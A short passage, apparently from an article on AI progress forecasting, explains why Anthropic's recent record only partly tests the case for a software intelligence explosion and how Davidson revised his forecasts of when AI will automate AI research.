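Anthropic's recent record only partly tests the second link, because the company kept adding computing power throughout the year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but compute still grew steadily and presumably contributed to the progress. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth. Davidson therefore greatly changed his forecast of when AI will fully automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of the chance that an explosion will follow.
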